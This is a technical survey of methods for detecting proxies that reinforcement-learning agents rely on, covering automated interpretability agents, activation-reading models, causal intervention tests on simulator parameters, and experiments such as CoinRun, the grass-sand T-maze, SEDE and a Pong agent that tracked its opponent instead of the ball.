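The examples that activate a feature most show what usually accompanies it, but only an experiment can separate the possible causes. The Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA, 2024) is a language model that experiments on image networks by writing short programs. It can look up the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. If the top images all show flowers in a vase, it can remove the flowers and measure again. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA to label visual concepts and has it conclude after 25 rounds.

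*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces a successor, SAIA, that tests its own conclusions. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for two sets of images, one that the network should score high and one that it should score low. If the actual scores do not separate the sets clearly enough, SAIA examines the failures and starts another round. In one case, SAIA had concluded that a network recognized teddy bears best in educational settings. In the test images, bears held by children scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis.

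To measure how often such agents are right, Li and colleagues built 130 image networks with known dependencies. Each combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when some other attribute is missing, such as a beach behind a bird. SAIA's answers predicted the networks' behavior better than those of a MAIA-style agent, and better than the best of ten such agents' answers. SAIA also found undocumented dependencies in existing networks. For instance, YOLOv8, which the researchers tested as a detector for driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A developer would want to know about such a proxy before training a driving policy.

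SAIA did much worse on networks that needed either of two attributes than on networks that needed both. Li and colleagues made five networks of each kind. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five that needed both, but in only one of the five that needed either. The MAIA-style agent never identified both. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops looking once it has found one attribute that works. This is a serious weakness for the pilot procedure, because if a developer breaks only one of two proxies, the trained agent can still use the other.

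SAIA was also less accurate when a feature's behavior was unusual, as with an apron detector that responds more to aprons on men. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language model's priors about the world. Proxies in a game can be far stranger, such as the speed squares in the corner of the CoinRun screen.

The image generator is another limit. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests on generated images favor overly specific descriptions, because the prompts do not list everything the images contain. Generated images are an even bigger problem for a game-playing agent. The CoinRun network behaved unpredictably on images the game could not produce, and an image editor asked to remove a coin might also change the wall behind it. It would make more sense to give the agent that writes the descriptions control of the game itself.

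### Putting activations into words

Some recent methods train a language model to read activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert activations from one language model into the prompt of another, next to a question in plain English. The second model, the oracle, starts as a copy of the first. It learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a review was positive or which words came just before the activations.

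The oracles can answer questions quite unlike those they were trained on. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The oracles matched or beat the best available method on three of four such tests. But they read whole activations, and when Karvonen and colleagues added training on single dictionary features, the results were mixed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, so a proxy may be present even if an oracle doesn't mention it.

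*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train models to describe activations without known correct descriptions. One model turns an activation vector h into a paragraph of text, and a second turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to carry as much information about h as possible. The trained systems account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

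This method helped to find a fault in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian and other languages. The generated text suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of the other language. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. Similarly, a developer hopes to look inside a pilot agent and then trace a fault to its cause in training.

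The generated text also contains invented details. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, it may name a king the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighboring tokens. They also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used the difference to steer the model, which worked about half the time. A theme was enough to guide a search through training data, but a developer choosing between a wall's height, texture and position needs the details, which are the least reliable part.

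Neither method transfers directly to a small game-playing network. Both start from copies of the language model under study, which can already read and write, and the CoinRun network can't. A developer could train a separate language model on activations paired with sentences that the simulator generates from its records. But that model would learn to mention only what those sentences cover, so it would have the same limitation as a probe.

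### When the network is a policy

Jin's and Rogers's teams used vision-language models on robot videos, showing that machines can describe what happens when a policy's feature is active. Scoring those descriptions is harder than with text, because an explainer for a language model gets the same words as the network it describes, while an explainer for an agent has to recognize objects in small, stylized frames that look little like its training images. Giving it the game state in words, such as the positions of the coin and the monsters, would help, but that text would leave out anything the developer didn't include in the state, like a pattern in the background art.

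Many features of an agent also depend on time. A single frame can't show whether a monster is approaching, or how many steps have passed since the level began. Even in text, Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to miss features that depend on long passages, because it uses passages of only 32 tokens. With an agent, both the explainer and the scorer would need clips. The silent examples should include clips of the same objects moving differently, because otherwise the description "monster" would score as well as "monster approaching".

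*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) deals with time by grouping situations instead of naming features. The method adds a module to the agent's network that places each frame on a two-dimensional map and assigns it to one of several clusters. Consecutive frames in the same cluster form a clip, and people could often sum up a cluster's clips in a sentence, much like naming a skill. Fifteen people watched clips from Ninja, Jumper and FruitBot, three games from the same set as CoinRun, and rated statements about how interpretable the clusters were. The average ratings were above 4 out of 5, except for two of the three statements about FruitBot.

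This could help an engineer divide a pilot's behavior into parts, but each cluster covers a whole situation and does not identify the object or setting the agent relies on. The module is also part of training, and the policy receives the cluster number as an input, so an ordinary final agent might learn something different from the pilot.

Even an accurate description then has to become a parameter and a range of values. "Buzzsaw" could refer to the number of buzzsaws, their positions or their appearance, and it doesn't specify how far to vary any of these. Descriptions can also be vague. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and they suggest that a programming language might work better than English. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) moves toward this by describing features of language models in a structured language.

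For a game, a structured description could be a condition the simulator can check, such as "a wall within three squares of the character while it is moving right". The engineer could calculate precision and recall exactly on every recorded frame, without a second model's judgment. Ahmed and colleagues' list of simulator facts is similar, but it covers the current state or the next action, and a parameter that shapes the whole episode is one step removed from these.

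None of these studies scores descriptions by whether they name the right simulator parameter. A test could borrow the design of Li and colleagues' benchmark. Experimenters would train pilot agents in several games, creating a known proxy in each by fixing one parameter, as the standard version of CoinRun does with the coin's position. A machine would describe the agents' features and try to pick the fixed parameter from the full list. The experimenters would compare its accuracy with chance and with that of an engineer who had seen the same clips. They would also need to retrain the agents over the range the machine suggested, because varying the right parameter over too narrow a range could leave the proxy in place.

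## When an environment factor matches a feature

A correct label names something in the game, such as the end wall, but several simulator parameters may affect it. To choose among them, the developer needs a testable definition of a match.

### Three conditions for a match

A simulator turns parameters and a random seed into observations. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, put all the randomness of an agent and its environment into the seed, so that two runs with the same seed differ only because of what the experimenter changed. In the same way, let

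x = S(θ, ω)

be the frame that a simulator S produces from parameters θ and seed ω. The feature's response to the frame is z(x) = v · h(x), with v and h as before. Now change one parameter from a to b, keep the seed and the other parameters the same, and call the two frames x_a and x_b. The parameter matches the feature if it meets three conditions:

1. Sensitivity: the feature responds to the change. Averaged over many seeds, |z(x_b) − z(x_a)| is clearly larger than it is for unrelated parameters.
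2. Specificity: the change leaves other task-relevant factors alone. If the parameter controls the wall, the monsters and gaps stay where they were.
3. Mediation: the change affects the agent's behavior, and it does so through the feature.

To test mediation, the engineer shows the agent the changed frame but restores the feature to its old value:

h′ = h(x_b) + (z(x_a) − z(x_b)) v

Suppose removing the end wall lowers the probability of a jump from 60% to 20%, and restoring the feature, with the wall still gone, raises it to 50%. That undoes 30 of the 40 percentage points, so about three quarters of the effect goes through this feature and the rest through others.

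An engineer who finds that the parameter changes the feature, and separately that the feature changes behavior, can't infer that the feature mediates the parameter's effect on behavior. The parameter might change the feature only on frames where later layers don't use the feature. Similarly, a member of the 2020 team said that if a coin feature contributes less to the value estimate when the coin is in an unusual place, the early layers may be detecting the coin less strongly, or the later layers may be giving the feature less weight. The member thought it was probably a mixture of both.

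### Changes that alter too much

A change meant to alter one environment factor can easily alter others without anyone noticing. In causal inference, a change that does this is called a fat-hand intervention, as a thick finger might press two keys at once. For example, lengthening a CoinRun level moves the end wall, but it also moves the coin, adds obstacles and delays the reward. If the agent then behaves differently, any of these changes could be the reason.

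In an early analysis, Langosco and colleagues studied a network trained on the original CoinRun, using levels with moved coins from a later version of the game. The later version lacks the two squares that show the character's speed, so the frames differed from the training frames in an unintended way as well as in the coin's position.

A setting that moves the coin can also rearrange the monsters, even when the seed is fixed. Many level generators draw random numbers in sequence, so one extra draw for the coin can shift every later draw. It is safer to generate the level first and then move the coin in the finished game state.

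An intervention is not fat-handed just because changing the factor has later effects. A character that no longer meets a wall will run farther and see different frames, but those are effects of the wall being gone. It is therefore best to check specificity on the first frame after the change, before the agent's actions can affect anything else.

### An invented example with a wall and a coin

Suppose a feature's response is the sum of 0.8 if the end wall is in view and 0.1 if the coin is in view. In ordinary training levels the wall and coin always come into view together, so the engineer sees only responses of 0 and 0.9. Any two weights that add up to 0.9 would fit these responses, including 0.1 and 0.8, or 1.2 and −0.3. More training frames would not show which weights are right, because each would have a response of either 0 or 0.9.

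An editable game can produce the missing combinations:

| | No coin | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wall | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A wall alone raises the feature's response from 0 to 0.8, and a coin alone raises it from 0 to 0.1, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.1. With both present the response is 0.9, the sum of the two weights, so the effects are additive. If a feature responded only to a coin beside a wall, its response would be 0 with neither object, 0 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. Adding separate weights for wall and coin could not describe that feature.

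The problem remains serious when the wall and coin are strongly but imperfectly correlated. If an engineer estimates both weights by linear regression and the correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be with no correlation. When ρ is 0.99, the variance is about 50 times as large.

The 2020 team suspected that correlations like this, created by the level generator and the agent's own behavior together, explained some odd heat maps. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature raised the estimated chance of success at one position and lowered it at a neighboring one. Because the agent's behavior contributes to the correlations, watching it play for longer may not remove them, and someone has to construct the combinations it doesn't encounter.

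### Breaking the link between proxy and goal

With these weights, the feature matches a parameter that controls the wall. But the remedy in CoinRun was to move the coin, which the feature hardly responds to. The match identifies the wall as the proxy. The developer then has to break the link between the wall and the goal, the coin, and can do so by moving either one.

The definition of a distinguishing level makes this precise. By the definition that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, a level θ does not distinguish a proxy P from the true goal G if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the goal:

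argmax_π V^P(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^G(π; θ)

Here V^P and V^G are a policy π's expected total rewards in that level under the proxy and the goal. A parameter is worth randomizing if some of its values produce levels where this fails by a wide margin. The parameter does not have to control the proxy.

In CoinRun, moving the goal is better because it makes the end wall, the right-hand edge and the time since the start unreliable cues all at once. The developer also knows the goal without inspecting the network, since they wrote the reward.

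Moving the goal does not separate it from a proxy that moves with it. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the partner always knew the route, so it would have followed any new route correctly. Only a less competent partner could separate the goal from the proxy. So the developer does need to know the proxy in some cases, and a pilot agent can help most in those.

A search for a coin feature might have found nothing in CoinRun anyway. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent with the coin at the far right and then moved the coin. They also trained a second network to decide, at each time step, whether the agent or an expert agent should choose the action. Given the raw frames, this network called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. Given activations from the agent's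 next-to-last layer instead, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. Their evidence comes from one late layer, so an earlier layer may still detect coins, as one did in the network the 2020 team studied. But an engineer who chose what to randomize based on the features near the agent's output could easily leave out the coin.

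The same experiment shows how moving the goal can create a new proxy. The network that received the agent's activations mostly called the expert near ledges, because many of the moved coins lay on ledges. It could do well this way without information about the coin. Shah and colleagues also placed their coins by choosing a horizontal position and dropping the coin until it landed on something solid. This helps keep coins reachable, but no coin ever hangs in the air, so being on a surface remains linked to the goal.

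### How much the coin has to move

Two studies trained CoinRun agents with varied coin positions. Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin moved by placing it at random in a chosen share of levels. They counted misgeneralization only when the agent reached the end without the coin, so deaths along the way did not count. Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move by placing it at random within a region at the right-hand end. They averaged results over ten training runs and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. The table also includes a maze from Langosco and colleagues and the three grid-world games from Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

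| Game | What varied in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Share of levels with a randomly placed coin | 2% greatly reduced misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further |
| CoinRun (Shah and colleagues) | Size of the region where the coin could lie | The rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere |
| Maze with cheese in a corner (Langosco and colleagues) | Size of the corner region where the cheese could lie, from 1 to 16 | The agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large |
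| Cheese in the Corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Share of levels with the cheese away from the corner | Misgeneralization until about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Share of levels with the cheese and dish apart | Misgeneralization until about 1% |
| Keys and Chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Share of levels with many keys and few chests | Misgeneralization until about 10% |

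The agreement between the two CoinRun studies is encouraging because they used different training algorithms and Shah and colleagues' network had a memory. Neither study had to place coins evenly across the whole level in every episode, so a developer may be able to break a link with much less variation than full domain randomization.

The maze is a reason not to rely on this. When the cheese always lies near a corner, an agent can go to the corner first and look for the cheese from there. CoinRun agents could have used the same shortcut when the coin was placed in the last fifth of the level, but they learned to look for the coin. Nobody seems to have explained the difference, so a developer would have to find the necessary range by experiment.

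Moving the goal also doesn't always separate it from the proxy. The agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues still collected about 59% of moved coins. If the levels in the 2% experiment were similar, an agent that ignored the coins would have missed only about 41% of the moved ones, or coins in about 0.8% of training levels. A developer could break the link more efficiently by placing the goal where an agent following the proxy would miss it, such as on a high platform.

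### The grass-sand experiment

Déletang and colleagues give the clearest numbers on an agent that relies on the wrong factor. Their agents start at the base of a T-shaped maze and have to collect a pill at the end of the left or right arm. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor perfectly predicted the pill's side. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side.

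The experimenters first let both agents play in mazes with the usual pairing. Then they randomized either the pill's location or the floor, independently of the other. The table gives the probabilities they estimated from 1,000 runs.

| Situation | Choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, usual floor | Left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the right, usual floor | Right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
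| Experimenters put the pill on the left | Left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Experimenters put the pill on the right | Right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Experimenters make the floor grass | Left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Experimenters make the floor sand | Right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

The paper's description of the training mazes pairs sand with the left, but the last two rows imply that agent A learned to go left on grass. Either the description or the rows must have the floors reversed. Either way, agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill, although the two agents look almost identical until someone intervenes.

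The difference between observing and intervening comes down to how often each floor counts. When the experimenters only observe, the probability of going left with the pill on the left is

P(left | pill left) = Σ_f P(left | f, pill left) · P(f | pill left)

where f is the type of floor. When they place the pill themselves, it is

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(left | f, pill left) · P(f)

The "do" marks a value that someone has set from outside. Take an agent that always goes left on grass and right on sand, and suppose a pill on the left always comes with grass. The first formula gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. In the second, each floor has probability one half, so the result is 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½, which is close to Agent A's 0.536.

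Moving the pill showed that agent A did not rely on it, but not what agent A relied on instead. The experimenters had a specific hypothesis about the floor and tested it separately. Déletang and colleagues point out that identifying such a factor can be much harder than discovering the problem. A clear floor-texture feature in the network would suggest randomizing the floor, which would be a quick test. The experimenters did not look inside either agent, so they measured the factor's effect on behavior without testing whether the effect went through any particular feature.

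Agent B also shows that the remedy can work. Its training mazes had the same floors and pill locations as agent A's, with no more variety in either, and differed only in how the two were paired.

### Environments with one correlation broken

Choosing which correlation to break can be partly automated. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, look for decisions that depend on an unreliable correlation. Their method works on variables in the game state, such as a taxi passenger's destination, which are environment factors in the sense used here. It has four steps:

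1. Find critical states, where the agent's value estimate is higher than in any state it could reach with its next action. These tend to come just before a reward.
2. In each one, set a single factor to a new value. Keep the result only if its novelty, 1/√n, is above 0.9, where n is how often the state occurs in recordings of the agent. Two occurrences already give 0.71, so only states that occur once or never pass.
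3. Train a second policy with a randomly chosen set of factors hidden in each episode, so that it learns how to act with each set.
4. Run both policies in the altered states. Report a problem if the original agent fails and the second policy does much better with some factors hidden.

The comparison with the second policy handles an important kind of fat-hand intervention. Setting the destination to an unreachable square would make any agent fail, so the original agent's failure would not show that it relied on a proxy. If hiding a factor leads to success, the altered task must be solvable.

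Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method on agents they had deliberately trained to rely on proxies. In the taxi game, a description of the passenger correlated with the destination. They scrambled the destination during training, so the agent learned to rely on the description. The method examined 16 critical states, with about nine altered versions of each. It reported a problem at the four drop-off points, where the destination matters, and none at the pick-up points, where it does not. After Gajcin and Dusparic retrained the agent to use the destination once the passenger was aboard, the method no longer reported a problem.

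A second game shows why the developer should randomize the link and not just the factor. The agent had learned to copy the car in front instead of watching the traffic light, and the method identified the case where that car drives through a red light. In retraining, the car sometimes ran the red light, so the agent could no longer rely on it as a guide to the light. Making the car's movements meaningless would have been the wrong fix, because the agent still needs to watch the car to avoid hitting it.

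These are small games with a handful of named variables. In the taxi game, the second policy learned only four of the 32 possible sets of factors, and the experimenters worked out by hand where the agent should use different sets. With a few dozen parameters, there would be far too many sets to try them all.

*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes an agent that breaks such correlations by playing. In the game, food restores health and keys open chests. The food lies close to a key, so the agent usually has a key when it eats. A simple causal model fitted to its play therefore contains a false link from keys to better health. Correcting the model requires episodes in which the agent uses up its key on a chest before eating.

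They tried three ways of rewarding an agent for producing such episodes. The first rewards the agent for making a suspected cause high while its suspected effect is low. The second rewards setting one variable to a chosen value. The third rewards any behavior that the current model predicts badly. All three found the correct model more often than random play or play for the game's normal reward. Rewarding prediction errors worked best in their main comparison, because the other methods first had to pick the right variable or connection to test.

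The method that set a single variable also changed others, which is known as the fat-hand problem. Volodin and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalizing changes in the averages and variances of the other variables. This did not work because the agent found a new way to produce the same statistics. It worked better to keep part of the previous reward, so that the agent's behavior stayed close to what it had been.

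The resulting model describes the game, not the agent, so it cannot show which correlation a pilot relies on. The developer could still use it to list correlations that ordinary play never breaks and compare them with the features found in the pilot.

### Why the match may not be unique

Several features can match one parameter, as with the CoinRun network's backup buzzsaw detectors. To measure the parameter's full effect, the engineer would have to restore all these features at once.

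One feature can also match several parameters. The 2020 team's coin feature responded to the speed display as well as to coins. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests may have had a similar problem with keys. The game shows collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. If a single feature responds to keys in both the maze and the corner, it matches two parameters, the number of keys in the maze and the display of collected keys. Randomizing the number of keys would not teach the agent to ignore the display.

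The match can also change with the random seed, as the maze agents' preferences did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found some outliers as rare as one agent in 500, and a handful of pilot runs would probably miss them.

Collecting more frames alone cannot remove the ambiguity. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that no method can, in general, recover the separate factors behind a set of unlabeled images without further assumptions about the data or the method. If independent factors could have produced the images, infinitely many other sets of factors could have produced exactly the same distribution of images, with each new factor mixing all the old ones.

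A simple case shows why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent factors, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The mixtures u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. A simulator that takes u₁ and u₂ as its parameters, and converts them back to z₁ and z₂ before drawing each frame, would produce the same images equally often. If z₁ were a wall's height and z₂ a monster's speed, no collection of unlabeled images could show that these were the real settings and the mixtures were not. Sparse dictionaries avoid the theorem by assuming that only a few directions are active at a time, so the directions they find can be trusted only to the extent that this assumption holds.

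Interventions can remove the ambiguity. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under some conditions on how the factors produce the observations, data from interventions that set individual factors to fixed values can be enough to recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. With less complete interventions, a recovered factor can stay mixed with a few others. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2023) showed that when all the relationships are linear, one intervention on each hidden factor is enough, but if any factor lacks an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well.

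A developer with a simulator can find the parameters in the code and set them, which is more than these theorems assume. But the last result still applies to anything the developer cannot adjust. If no setting separates the wall from the coin, the developer cannot tell whether the feature's weights are 0.8 for the wall and 0.1 for the coin, or the reverse.

The theorems also don't imply that a pilot's feature will correspond to a single factor. Training rewards the agent for acting well, and a feature that mixes wall and coin may be entirely adequate for that. Interventions would then reveal the weights in the mixture, and the developer might have to vary more than one parameter.

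## Finding the factor with a simulator or an editable game

An engineer can use the conditions for a match to test a parameter, but someone has to propose the parameter first, and a simulator may have dozens of settings that could plausibly affect a feature. A computer can search these settings automatically, or a person can examine how the agent makes its decisions, guess what it relies on, and edit the game to check.

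### Searching a simulator for the cause of a failure

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, an automatic method that traces a network's mistakes back to simulator parameters. SEDE is designed for networks that recognize images, and it starts from failures, whereas a developer with a pilot agent starts from a suspected proxy. But it covers every step from activity inside the network to a range of parameter values, and then to retraining.

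The team worked with IEE Sensing, a company that makes sensors for car interiors. Two of their networks judge which way a person's head is turned, and a third locates 27 points that outline the eyes, brows, nose and mouth. All three trained on simulated faces first and then on a mixture that included photographs. When a network gets a photograph wrong, nobody knows which simulator settings would produce a similar image, so SEDE has to find them. It has four steps:

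1. Cluster the failures. For each photograph that the network got wrong, the program calculates how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the output, which gives a relevance map. It then groups photographs with similar maps, on the assumption that they failed for the same reason.
2. Search the simulator's parameters for images that fall in each cluster. Some of these should fail, and each failing image should have a close neighbor that does not.
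3. Learn rules that separate the failing images from the others by their parameter values.
4. Generate new images from the ranges in the rules, and retrain the network on them.

The second step does most of the work. Each candidate is a list of parameter values. The simulator draws the face, the network processes it, and the program compares the resulting relevance map with that of the most typical photograph in the cluster. It divides the difference by the cluster's radius to get a distance d, so a candidate with d ≤ 1 is in the cluster. A genetic algorithm keeps 25 candidates and spends 100 rounds combining and mutating their values. It tries to minimize this score:

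score = d, if d > 1

score = similarity to the nearest other candidate, if d ≤ 1

Similarity is at most 1, so any candidate inside the cluster beats any candidate outside it. Once all the candidates are inside, the algorithm can improve the score only by making them more varied. If the score didn't reward variety, all 25 might show blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees, and eye color would seem to matter.

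Two more searches then look for a failing image near each of these candidates, and for a passing image near each failing one. The rule learner uses these pairs to locate where failures begin. In one example, the rules predict a failure if the head is turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees and a correct answer if the angle is below 13.34 degrees.

Using close pairs produces rules that leave out anything the failing and passing images share. If everyone in a cluster is looking up, the rules omit this, even though looking up may be necessary for the failure. Fahmy and colleagues therefore add each missing parameter's range among the failing images. A developer can't tell whether such a range describes a real condition or just the part of the simulator that the search happened to explore.

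### How well the search worked

One simulator had 13 parameters and the other had 23, including freckles, eye color and the position of the lamp. The failures formed 31 clusters across the three networks. SEDE produced images in 27 of these clusters, then learned rules for 26.

To test the rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images from each. In 25 of the 26 cases, the network was significantly less accurate on these images than on random simulated ones. For one head-pose cluster, accuracy was 6.2%, compared with 87.0% on random images. For another cluster of the same network, it was 79.8%, so some rules describe only slightly difficult conditions.

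The failures usually involved several parameters at once. In 20 of the 26 clusters, at least a quarter of the parameters had less than half the variance they had in random images. The search will therefore probably return several parameters rather than one.

The team then retrained each network with 50 new images per cluster. For comparison, they retrained it with the same number of random simulated images, and with the images from a random pool that HUDD, their earlier clustering method, found closest to the clusters. The table gives accuracy on photographs, averaged over ten repetitions.

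| Network | Before retraining | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial points, 13-parameter simulator | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |
| Head pose, 13-parameter simulator | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head pose, 23-parameter simulator | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |

SEDE improved on the original networks by 4.50 to 18.65 percentage points, and on the better of the two alternatives by 6.19 to 10.35 points. Adding random images made two of the networks worse, which is another reason not to randomize everything. But those two used the simpler simulator, whose less realistic faces may also have contributed.

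The head-pose results are less general than they seem, because all the test photographs for those two networks show the same person. For every method, the team retrained three times and kept the run with the highest accuracy on the test photographs. This probably inflates all the retrained accuracies slightly, but it doesn't favor SEDE over the alternatives.

The searches were slow. The 13-parameter simulator took 20 seconds to draw an image, and the 23-parameter one took 100. The three searches for each cluster took a total of about 80 hours with the first simulator and 400 with the second. Running the searches one after another for all 11 of the second simulator's clusters would take about 4,400 hours.

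### Clusters the search could not explain

SEDE found no images for four clusters, three for head pose and one for facial points, all from networks that used the 13-parameter simulator. With the 23-parameter simulator, it found images for every head-pose cluster, which supports Fahmy and colleagues' view that the simpler simulator gave them too little control.

But a search can fail to reach a cluster even when the simulator has the right parameter. Given the same amount of time, a standard genetic algorithm reached only 23 clusters, four fewer than SEDE. A developer whose search fails should try a better one before concluding that nothing in the simulator matches.

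SEDE failed differently on a fifth cluster, where it found images with the right relevance maps but none that the network got wrong. Fahmy and colleagues think the cause may have been jewelry, which the simulator cannot draw, although it can draw visible veins and oily skin. If so, no range of the existing parameters would have reproduced the failure.

This case is more worrying than the other four because the first search seemed to succeed. If the team had stopped there and looked for what the images had in common, they might have blamed the angle of the head or the lighting. They discovered the problem only because they also required the images to cause the failure. For a pilot agent, the equivalent check is whether the settings found by the search change the agent's behavior as well as the feature's response.

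### Searching for a feature

A developer with a pilot agent can often skip the difficult part of SEDE. The pilot's frames come from the simulator, so the developer can record the parameter values for each one. Fahmy and colleagues point out that an ordinary rule learner can then find what the failing images have in common without any search. To apply this to a feature, the developer would record the feature's response in many levels and train a decision tree to predict it from the parameters.

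However, the tree can only include parameters that varied, so the frozen pilot needs to play levels in which as many parameters as possible vary, including those that will stay fixed in training.

For a feature that is rarely active, the engineer could reuse the earlier search, replacing the distance to a cluster with the feature's response. The program would look for the parameters θ that maximize the average of z(S(θ, ω)) over several seeds ω. For each setting that activates the feature strongly, it would then look for a nearby setting where the feature is inactive.

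This search only considers images that the game can draw, so it can't end in clouds of color as gradient-based visualization can. It also doesn't need failures to start from, which is useful because an agent that follows a proxy still succeeds in the pilot's training levels. The disadvantage is that the engineer has to choose the feature, whereas SEDE uses the failures to determine what needs explaining.

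The pairs of nearby settings would work like small interventions. For example, the invented feature responds with 0.8 to the end wall and 0.1 to the coin. If the simulator has separate settings for the two, the search could find a pair of levels that differ only in the wall, and the large change in response would identify the wall as the factor. If one setting controls both, the wall and coin will appear and disappear together, and the rule will show only that the feature is active near the end of the level. A pair may also differ in several parameters, so the engineer should change each one separately before trusting the rule.

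The search should take much less compute in a simple game. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent for 200 million steps in about 30 GPU hours, or roughly 1,850 steps per second. At that speed, testing 25 candidates in each of 100 rounds would take less than half an hour, even if every candidate played a full 1,000-step episode each round. Averaging over ten seeds would take less than four hours. Fahmy and colleagues' experiments do not show how well such a search would work on an agent, where the frames depend on the agent's actions as well as the parameters.

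### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

The other route depends on a person noticing something odd. In Pong, two players move their paddles up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) trained Pong agents whose decisions a person can follow. A program lists the objects on the screen and their positions, and fixed formulas turn these into quantities such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to play from these quantities, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. Every input already has a name, so nobody has to label features.

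The tree for Pong showed that the agent chose its moves mainly by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers' explanation was that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. When they let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames, the correlation between the opponent's height and the ball's was 0.996.

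With a correlation this high, ordinary play gives very little evidence of which object an agent is using. By the formula given earlier for the wall and coin, each estimated weight would have about 125 times the variance it would have if the ball and opponent moved independently. Importance maps did not help either. For agents with ordinary deep networks, they marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

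Delfosse and colleagues tested the explanation with two edited versions of the game. In one, the opponent keeps playing but its paddle is invisible. In the other, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent hits it back. With the paddle invisible, both the readable agents and the deep ones fell to about the level of random play.

Hiding the paddle changes only the picture, not how the ball moves. But the network wasn't trained on frames without the opponent, so it might fail just because they are unfamiliar. Stopping the opponent keeps all three objects on the screen and breaks the link between the paddle and the ball, but it also changes how the opponent plays. Poor performance in both versions is much stronger evidence than poor performance in only one.

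The proxy was first found in a readable agent, and deep agents relied on it too. The readable agent therefore served as a kind of pilot for agents with a completely different design. This is encouraging for the pilot procedure, although a single shared proxy doesn't show how often a proxy found in a readable agent would also appear in deep agents.

### Repairing the agent without randomizing

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the readable agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it. The new agent scored about as well as the original in ordinary Pong and could also play against an invisible opponent. They also trained agents with an added reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and these did not rely on the opponent either.

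The first repair changed what the agent could see and the second changed its reward, so neither was randomization. Removing an input guarantees that the agent can't use it directly, whereas randomizing it doesn't. But removal only works if the agent never needs the input, and in Gajcin and Dusparic's driving game the agent sometimes needs to know about the car in front.

Removing an item from a list of named objects is also much easier than removing it from an image. For an agent that plays from pixels, the developer would have to erase the opponent's paddle from every frame. Randomization would instead leave the paddle visible and make the opponent stop or move differently in some episodes, so that the paddle's position no longer reliably indicated where the ball was.

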